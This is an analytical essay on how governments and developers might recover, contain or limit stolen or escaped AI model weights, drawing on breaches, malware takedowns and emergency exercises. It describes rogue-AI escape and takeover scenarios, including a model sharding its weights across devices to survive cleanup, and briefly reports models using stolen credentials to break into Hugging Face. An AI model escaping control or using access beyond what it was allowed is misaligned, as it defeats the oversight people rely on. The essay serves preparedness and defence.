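Fireworks AI runs AI models, mostly open-weight ones, for other companies and helps them train their own versions. On 6 October 2026, it discovered someone using its internal credentials without permission. Fireworks reported in its first bulletin that the intruder had reached some customers' passwords and access keys, but that it had no evidence of access to customers' models (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*).

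Fireworks revised that account on 9 November. Its investigators found that, for a limited set of accounts, the October intrusion had also affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Fireworks also disclosed a separate breach, on 24 October, in which an intruder got into its development machines through an outside cloud provider and reached more customer data.

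How serious the loss of weights was depends on what "incomplete" means. If the attackers got only some of a model's files, they probably can't run it. If they got a checkpoint from an unfinished training run, they may have a working model that is slightly worse than the final one. They could also have got an adapter, a small set of extra weights that companies often train to customise an open model. An adapter works only together with the original model, but a thief could download that for free. Fireworks has not said which of these the attackers reached, or whose models they were.

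Fireworks responded by replacing credentials, isolating the affected systems and reporting the breach to the police. It also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). These steps make another theft harder but have no effect on files the attackers have already copied, and Fireworks has not reported recovering any.

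The experience of Notion, which makes office software, shows how little a customer can do at that point. Fireworks told Notion about the breach on the evening of 2 November. Notion had cut its connection by the next morning, and on 4 November it deleted all its data from Fireworks' systems, according to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). Two days later Fireworks warned that attackers might have accessed Notion's customer data. It turned out that they had reached chat transcripts, and Notion's deletion did not remove any copies they had taken.

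The public learned about the weights 34 days after Fireworks found the first intrusion. If Barnett is right that the authorities have their best chance while only a few people have the file, a month is a long time. The delay may have been unavoidable, because investigators often need weeks to establish what an intruder opened. If an owner starts a recall only when it is sure what is missing, the recall will usually start late.

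The attackers may not have wanted model weights. Fireworks linked the breach to criminals who steal access to AI models and resell it, a practice called LLMjacking. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's security researchers had seen such thefts run up charges of more than $100,000 in a day. These criminals mainly need working passwords, but they could still sell or publish any weights they came across.

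### Stolen access and stolen weights

In April 2026 a group of unauthorised users got into Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered to only about 40 companies. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that the group had been using the model continuously since its release, apparently not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim that the group had got in through a supplier's systems.

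There is no sign that the group obtained the weights, although some headlines called this a leak. Anthropic could therefore end the group's access by closing accounts or, if it couldn't tell which accounts the group was using, by shutting down the service. It was harder to notice the group's access than to end it. David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable.

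Public evidence suggests that thefts of weights have been rarer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Read literally, that seems to conflict with the NovelAI case, in which an intruder took a model and the company confirmed both the intrusion and the leak. The finding makes more sense if it refers to leading general-purpose models, which the passage discusses.

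The finding appears to have held for those models up to early December 2026. Fireworks has confirmed that attackers reached weights, but not that any belonged to a frontier model. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. A foreign intelligence service would try to leave no trace, and a developer that found a trace might not disclose it, since California's law does not require it to report a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

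### Removing published models from companies that want to comply

The Republican chairs of two House committees concluded on 20 November 2026 that the Chinese open-weight models American companies use would take years to remove later, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs consider the models a security risk and want to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The companies they named include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. A recall should be easiest in cases like this, where the holders of the copies are known and willing to obey.

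A company can delete a model from its servers in minutes, but replacing it would take years. If the company trained an open model on its own data, it has to repeat the training on a new model, then test every product that used the old one, because two models rarely respond to the same instructions in the same way. It also has to find out which of its suppliers use the model, which they may not have disclosed.

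The US effort to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from small telephone networks is a discouraging precedent. In 2020, Congress set up a programme to pay for the work. The Federal Communications Commission later estimated the cost at about $5 billion, but Congress provided only $1.9 billion at first and did not cover the rest until December 2024. Software is easier to replace than radios on towers, so replacing a recalled AI model should be faster and cheaper.

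Notion's experience suggests that an individual company can move quickly. It had used Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its product, and it cut the connection overnight, but it had to switch off a feature that depended on Fireworks. Most companies probably have to choose between removing a model at once, which will stop some products from working, and taking much longer to keep everything running.

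The chairs have a reason to stress how slow removal would be, because the slowness is an argument for acting before more companies adopt the models. But even a slow and partial removal might achieve most of what they want. If they are worried about American industry depending on Chinese software, a forgotten copy on an old DoorDash server would matter little.

No such programme would reach people who downloaded the models privately. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that no one can make sure their copies receive safety updates either. But a government can make a model much less common in workplaces.

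### Police action against Cobalt Strike

Police have more experience with other software that its owner can no longer control. Security consultants use a program called Cobalt Strike to imitate attacks on clients' networks, with the clients' permission. The American company Fortra sells it to vetted customers. Criminals use unlicensed copies, often of old versions, to move through the networks of hospitals and other victims before locking their files for ransom.

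The attacker runs a control server, and a small program called Beacon on each victim's computer contacts that server for instructions. The server therefore has to be reachable over the internet and reply in a form Beacon can interpret. Security researchers can find many of these servers by sending messages to large numbers of internet addresses and looking for the characteristic replies.

Britain's National Crime Agency led an operation against the unlicensed copies from 24 to 28 June 2024. Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinated it and announced that police had reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of them (86%) were offline.

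Europol can't give orders to internet companies, so the operation relied heavily on cooperation. Police told the companies which addresses criminals were using, and the companies disabled the servers, much as they would after any credible complaint of abuse. If a company refused, national police forces could use their own powers.

Fortra had already obtained a court order in March 2023, together with Microsoft and Health-ISAC, an association that shares security information among health organisations. The order, from a federal court in New York, let them disrupt the criminals' servers and web addresses in the United States. They argued in part that the criminals were infringing copyright in Fortra's and Microsoft's code. A developer whose weights had been stolen could try a similar lawsuit, though a trade secret claim would probably work better than a copyright claim.

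Taking a server offline doesn't delete the criminal's copy of Cobalt Strike. The criminal can install it on another server the same day, so Fortra and its partners had to keep taking servers down. In March 2025 Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% over two years. It also said that servers now stayed up for an average of less than a week after discovery in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

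This is the most encouraging figure in the record, because it shows that persistent disruption can make unlicensed software much less useful without recovering it. But it probably overstates the benefit. Fortra could count only the copies that researchers could see, and criminals have more reason to hide theirs as the pressure grows. Some have also switched to other tools, such as the free, open-source Sliver, so a drop in the number of Cobalt Strike copies may not mean fewer attacks.

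If someone sold public access to a stolen AI model, police could use the same approach and report its server to the hosting company each time the service reappeared.

### Deleting malware from other people's computers

The FBI has deleted malicious software from computers whose owners had not asked for help. The Justice Department has published a fairly full account of one such operation, against the PlugX malware.

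PlugX is malware that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. According to the US Justice Department, the Chinese government paid a hacking group called Mustang Panda to develop a version that spread on USB sticks. Each computer infected with this version regularly contacted an internet address written into the malware. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia got control of that address for $7, after the hackers had apparently abandoned it. Sekoia then received messages from tens of thousands of infected computers a day.

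The malware's makers had included a command that made PlugX delete itself. French police and Sekoia worked out how to send that command, and the FBI tested whether it would damage anything else or collect the owner's files. When an infected American computer next contacted the address, the reply contained this command. The Justice Department announced in January 2025 that the operation had cleaned about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The FBI then notified owners through their internet providers.

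Nobody knows what share of infected machines that was. The command worked only on computers that made contact during the operation. It couldn't clean unplugged USB sticks, which could reinfect computers years later.

The FBI has used other methods when it had no ready-made delete command. In 2021 it removed web shells, small scripts that let hackers back into a server, from hundreds of American machines running Microsoft's Exchange email software. Hackers log in to a web shell at its web address, and the shell makes no connections of its own, so the FBI found the addresses and logged in with the hackers' own passwords. In 2023 it sent an uninstaller to computers infected with Qakbot, malware that criminals used to deliver ransomware, after redirecting the computers' traffic to servers it controlled. It had identified more than 700,000 infected computers worldwide, including over 200,000 in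 the United States.

The Qakbot malware returned within four months of its takedown because its developers still had the original program and could infect new machines. Similarly, if police deleted 10,000 copies of a stolen model from other people's computers, a thief who kept one copy on a disconnected drive could make more from it.

#### The legal authority

American judges can normally authorise searches only of property in their own district. Since December 2016, Rule 41(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let a judge approve a remote search of computers elsewhere if someone has used technology to hide a computer's location, or if the search is part of an investigation into unlawful damage to computers and the damaged machines are in five or more districts.

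The second situation suits malware, since an infected computer counts as damaged and infections are usually widespread. For PlugX, the Justice Department obtained nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania, the first in August 2024. The last expired on 3 January 2025. The rule allows agents to search for electronic information and to "seize or copy" it, but does not mention deletion. The department's theory is that deleting malware amounts to seizing something used to commit a crime. Agents must also make reasonable efforts to tell the owner about the search, but they can do this afterwards.

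How well the rule would work for weights depends on whose machine they are on. It fits best if a model has broken into other people's computers and copied itself there, because it has damaged those computers in much the same way malware does. A stolen file doesn't damage the thief's own server. But if the thief has hidden the server's location, for example by routing traffic through an anonymity network, a judge could still approve a remote search under the other part of the rule. If the police know where the server is, they can seize it with an ordinary warrant.

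A person who lawfully downloaded a published model commits no crime by having the file, even if the developer has since withdrawn the model as dangerous, so the police have no grounds for a warrant. A legislature would first have to make possession illegal. The rule also doesn't give the FBI authority over computers abroad. The FBI deleted PlugX only from machines in the United States, while the French authorities worked separately with other countries.

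#### Where the comparison fails

The malware operations were possible only because the police could send the malware a command. PlugX contacted a server, and the web shells accepted logins. Model weights do neither, and the thief chooses the software that runs them. A model used on a private machine to write attack code or analyse stolen documents may therefore send nothing that outsiders could detect.

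Many people expose their models to the internet, usually by mistake. In January 2026, researchers at the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 publicly reachable machines running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models at home. Police could search for a stolen model in the same way and would probably catch some careless users, but a spy agency would be unlikely to leave its copy exposed.

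Someone who steals a valuable model also has different motives from the owner of a computer infected with PlugX, who gained nothing from the malware and had no reason to resist its removal. The thief will keep backups and may move them when other copies disappear. In this respect the thief is more like a criminal with a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike, and police never claimed to have deleted those copies.

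Malware is the closer comparison for a model that spreads by itself. The owners of the machines would want it gone, and a model that breaks into new computers has to send traffic over the internet, which security teams can detect. A large model also keeps several expensive chips busy, so the owner of a data centre should notice it sooner than an office worker would notice a small malicious program like PlugX. But police could send the model a delete command only if they found a flaw in the software running it, or if its copies took instructions from a server they could seize. Otherwise they would have to ask each owner to remove it, or get a warrant to remove it themselves.

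## Emergency plans for copies that cannot be found

The FBI could delete the PlugX malware because infected computers contacted an address that the authorities controlled, but a thief's private copy of an AI model may contact nobody. If the police can't find the copy, a cloud company can't cut it off, and the police have no machine to search with a warrant. Governments then have to plan for the damage the copy could do.

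A model that spreads by itself could be even harder to find, because it might keep moving. Air and colleagues distinguish between people releasing a self-copying model on purpose, as criminals already do with computer worms, and a model copying itself on its own initiative. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud servers. But a model with stolen credentials can use the account of a customer who has already passed those checks. OpenAI's models used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face in July 2026.

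Investigators looking for a missing copy would have little experience to draw on. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect such a model from public information, calls it a fundamentally new kind of threat actor. The model's owner may not know that it is still running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "shadow population" of copies that an organisation believes it has shut down. Outsiders could still trace the copies' actions to that organisation, which would give investigators somewhere to start.

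### Weights stolen by a foreign state

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US government could handle three hypothetical emergencies. In one, an American company has a new model that makes its AI research about ten times faster. The company plans to pause development for a few months because its safeguards aren't ready. US intelligence agencies see signs that foreign governments know about the model and may try to steal it. The company limits access to the weights and has a programme to catch disloyal employees, but an insider helps a foreign state steal the weights.

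While the developer pauses, the thief uses the stolen model to develop stronger ones. The thief may lose control of a system that the developer thought unsafe to run, or may keep control and use the model to attack other countries. Either way, the pause gives the thief a chance to overtake the developer.

Officials would therefore need to detect a planned theft before it happens. Wasil and colleagues propose doing this mainly through traditional intelligence work, such as intercepting foreign communications. After a credible warning, the government could lock down the data centre, confront the suspected state through diplomats, or disrupt its hackers' operations before the theft. The most dangerous research could move to a national laboratory, where the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies would handle security.

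The plan covers little of what should happen after the theft. Wasil and colleagues list steps for the first 48 hours of a different emergency, in which a company is losing control of its own model: halt development, secure the weights, and bring together AI and national security experts. They offer no such list for stolen weights, but they write that the weights cannot be "unreleased" and that the government might have to coordinate with everyone who holds them. Barnett is similarly pessimistic about reversing an escape. But officials would still need instructions for what to do afterward, and they could do a good deal.

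Wasil and colleagues also looked at whether a warning would reach someone able to act on it. Developers had to report the results of formal safety tests to the federal government, but not dangers that engineers noticed during ordinary work. A junior official who heard about such a danger might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might not understand why a model that speeds up AI research is a security threat. Even if the right people understood the warning, they might have no plan to follow. Wasil and colleagues' recommendations included regular interviews with developers' staff, an expert hotline, inspectors based inside the companies, a dedicated emergency office and regular drills.

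### Which gaps have closed

Federal reporting duties have weakened since then, because in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order by President Biden that created them. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers. It also requires large developers to send regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, but these go to a state emergency office, not to federal security officials.

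The US government now relies mostly on companies' cooperation. Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025) describes a CISA playbook for companies to report and share details of threats to AI models. Anthropic made similar promises to the government in June 2026. These arrangements help when a company wants to disclose a danger. Wasil and colleagues wanted interviews and resident inspectors partly because a company might prefer not to disclose one.

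In October 2026 Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. It will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and public groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). As intelligence director, Clayton can take a warning straight to the president, so the task force could become the emergency office that Wasil and colleagues wanted if it also writes and rehearses plans.

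Written guidance has moved slowly. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to include AI in the standards that incident response teams follow. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, a presentation for a NIST workshop in May, list model theft as a type of incident. They were still asking whether the existing guidance was sufficient, and planned to start by updating advice on responding to cyberattacks on AI systems and writing recommendations for incidents in which people misuse AI or it malfunctions. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that the industry is also preparing for a worst case, but plans for handling public anger won't help anyone stop a model.

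A British government register of AI risks includes scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When an MP asked how departments coordinate their preparations for this, another minister cited research by the AI Security Institute, in a reply also on Parallel Parliament. Such research may help prevent an emergency, but it isn't a plan for how officials should respond to one.

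In Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), a British MP complains that there is no "big red button" to shut down a dangerous data centre, and proposes a law to create one. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants ministers to be able to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models during a crisis, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. These powers would make it easier to repeat what the US government did to Anthropic in June 2026. They would do little about a copy in an unknown place, unless the government was willing to shut down every data centre in the country.

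### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND, an American research organisation, has tested how officials might respond without a plan. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times that year with different groups of 11 to 14 people. The participants played senior members of the National Security Council, who advise the president.

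In the first round, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power companies. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks are reported around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The participants had to decide how to deal with that uncertainty, respond to the attack and prevent another. In the second round, a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread worldwide and begun taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

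Attribution mattered because the best responses to different culprits conflicted, and a government that guessed wrong could mobilise against a country whose help it urgently needed. If China was responsible, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks.

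If someone carried out an attack with a stolen model, investigators who recognised the model would know which developer had lost it, but not who was running it. Appearances could also mislead them. Anyone who had blamed a foreign state for the break-in at Hugging Face would have been wrong, because the intruder came from an American company's own test.

Participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have reached, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They doubted that the government could shut down selected machines, or even knew which ones were most at risk.

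Two groups also discussed the public's role, and neither reached agreement. Some members thought civilians might have to destroy machines that could be dangerous. Others replied that people would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former US officials, and most of the others were analysts. The exercise also revealed the culprit after a week, which might not happen in reality. The exercise is therefore better evidence of what officials would lack in such a crisis than of what they would decide. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread that far.

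### Three last resorts

Participants in the exercise suggested measures as extreme as electromagnetic pulse weapons to fight the rogue agents. Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote the report on the exercise, examined that idea and two others a month later in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He considered only measures that the United States might be able to take alone, quickly and worldwide. He assumed that an AI had spread around the globe, or soon would, and was about to cause a catastrophe, so these measures would not be used to recover a file from one thief.

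#### An electromagnetic pulse

One emergency plan would be to explode a nuclear warhead high above the ground to try to destroy the electronics the AI depends on. The explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires and circuits below. At its strongest, the pulse would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, which could permanently damage small components.

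One explosion produces a field close to that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 warheads, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The atmosphere would need time to recover between explosions.

Buildings also protect the equipment inside them. Metal walls without windows reduce the field to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may be particularly well shielded. Long cables pick up more energy than short ones, so the pulse would probably do more damage to the power grid than to an unplugged drive. People would then lose electricity and communications they needed to fight the AI. The pulse would also look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate.

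Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable. If officials knew which data centres to target, they could cut the power instead.

#### A global internet shutdown

Shutting down the internet would leave the AI's copies running, but it could stop them from spreading or working together. Vermeer considers three methods.

The first method uses the system through which networks share routes for internet traffic. If all the largest network companies withdrew their routes at the same time, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States, and automatic safeguards might reverse the change.

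An easier target is the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers. Nine are headquartered in the United States, and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If these servers were shut down, most lookups would take about a day to fail, because other servers keep copies of the records. An AI could also store the numerical addresses and do without names, which would be much harder for most people.

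The third method is to cut physical connections. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private connections would remain.

Any successful internet shutdown would also disrupt banks, emergency services, industrial plants and armed forces. It would not remove the AI, so officials would have to organise the removal without the internet. Vermeer thinks the first two methods might be feasible for a limited time, but that a capable AI might find ways around both.

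#### AI tools sent against the rogue AI

Vermeer's remaining option is to use other AI programs. One type, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up their processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. An off switch would let people stop the vermin afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first. The other type, a hunter/killer AI, would break into the same machines as the rogue AI and remove it.

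An AI used to hunt down a rogue AI would have to stay under its operators' control, and the restrictions that kept it obedient might also make it too weak to defeat an opponent that nobody controls. Its main advantage would be computing power, because its operators could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal what it used.

These tools would do less damage to infrastructure than the other options, though they would enter innocent people's computers. They could also get out of control and become a second emergency. Vermeer thinks they are more likely to work than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, but calls them highly speculative.

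He concludes that existing tools may not work against an AI that has spread worldwide, so governments should plan together in advance and try to prevent such an emergency. His pessimism applies mainly to the worst case, since he left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, that governments would probably try first.

### Why containment may not last

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) ranks local and global measures by severity. The mildest disrupt no more than a single data centre. The next level includes shutting down groups of data centres and parts of the network, and the highest includes shutting down the power supply. If the AI is actively resisting, each measure should stay in place until officials have verified that the threat is gone, because reconnecting everything too early would undo the progress made.

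Verifying that no copies remain could be extremely difficult. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that splits its weights among ordinary people's devices before anyone contains it. In this scenario, a small program monitors the news and restarts the model when the authorities relax their controls.

Suppose a one-terabyte model uses an error-correcting code, similar to the one that lets a scratched CD play. It could encode itself as 5,000 one-gigabyte pieces, store each on a different device, and be rebuilt from any 1,000 of them. Officials would have to clean more than 80% of those devices without knowing which ones they were. Gruetzemacher accepts that a model running across such devices might be very slow, but once restarted it could look for better hardware. A human thief has an easier task because they can hide the whole model on one drive.

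Leaving the network disconnected indefinitely, or replacing the hardware, would give much more certainty. Gruetzemacher doubts that any government would do either unless the damage was already close to threatening human survival.

### Limiting the harm

Governments also have milder options that make a copy less useful even if nobody finds it. They can begin by having the developer warn likely targets. These include software makers, hospitals and utilities if the model is good at hacking, and companies that make DNA to order if it can help design pathogens. Many of these companies screen orders for dangerous sequences, but in another scenario by Wasil and colleagues, a published model helps people design pathogens that this screening is unlikely to catch. The developer would therefore need to tell the companies what to look for, because a general announcement that a model had escaped would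 not help them much.

Patching is more effective against a model used for hacking. The developer still has the same model as the thief, and usually much more hardware. It can use the model to search widely used software, find many of the flaws the thief's copy would find, and report them first.

Suppose the stolen model could use one flaw to break into 1,000 companies, and 900 of them install a fix. The thief's copy is unchanged, but it can now use that flaw against only 100 companies. The same fix protects the 900 against other models and human hackers. The thief can look for another flaw, so defenders have to keep fixing flaws, probably until their ordinary tools are as good as the stolen model.

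The main constraint is the number of people available to write and install fixes, as the backlog of flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects shows. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, proposes that a coalition of companies provide money, tools and expertise to those who need the most help, including open-source projects, small businesses, and local water and electricity utilities.

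The developer can also send identifying marks to cloud companies and hosting sites abroad. Each company can check its own systems, so the developer doesn't need to know which one has the copy. Large internet platforms already share hashes of terrorist videos and child abuse images in a similar way. The developer can distribute the hash of its weights freely, but it should give secret test questions only to companies it trusts, in case the thief learns them. Like domestic checks, these will mostly catch careless users and people who try to resell the model.

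Such a warning has to reach other countries quickly. Smith and colleagues report that the Robot Insurgency participants thought they would need other countries' cooperation but would struggle to arrange it during a crisis, so they wanted plans for it in advance. Governments could agree now on whom to tell about stolen weights and how soon.

If a foreign state has the copy, other governments can threaten sanctions, but they can't verify that it has deleted the weights. They may do better to demand something they can observe, such as an end to attacks on hospitals. They can also ask the state to keep the weights secret and run the model under strict controls. Both are in the state's interest, since it would lose its advantage if the copy spread and would itself be in danger if it lost control of the model.

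Promises of restraint can have some effect even between rivals. In 2015 China agreed with the United States not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer such intrusions for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. A promise about a stolen model might also be temporary, but even a year would give defenders a chance to patch a lot of software. Participants in all four Robot Insurgency exercises thought it would help to set up a back channel to China before a crisis. Without one, the two governments would have to negotiate such a promise while each was trying to find out what the other had done.
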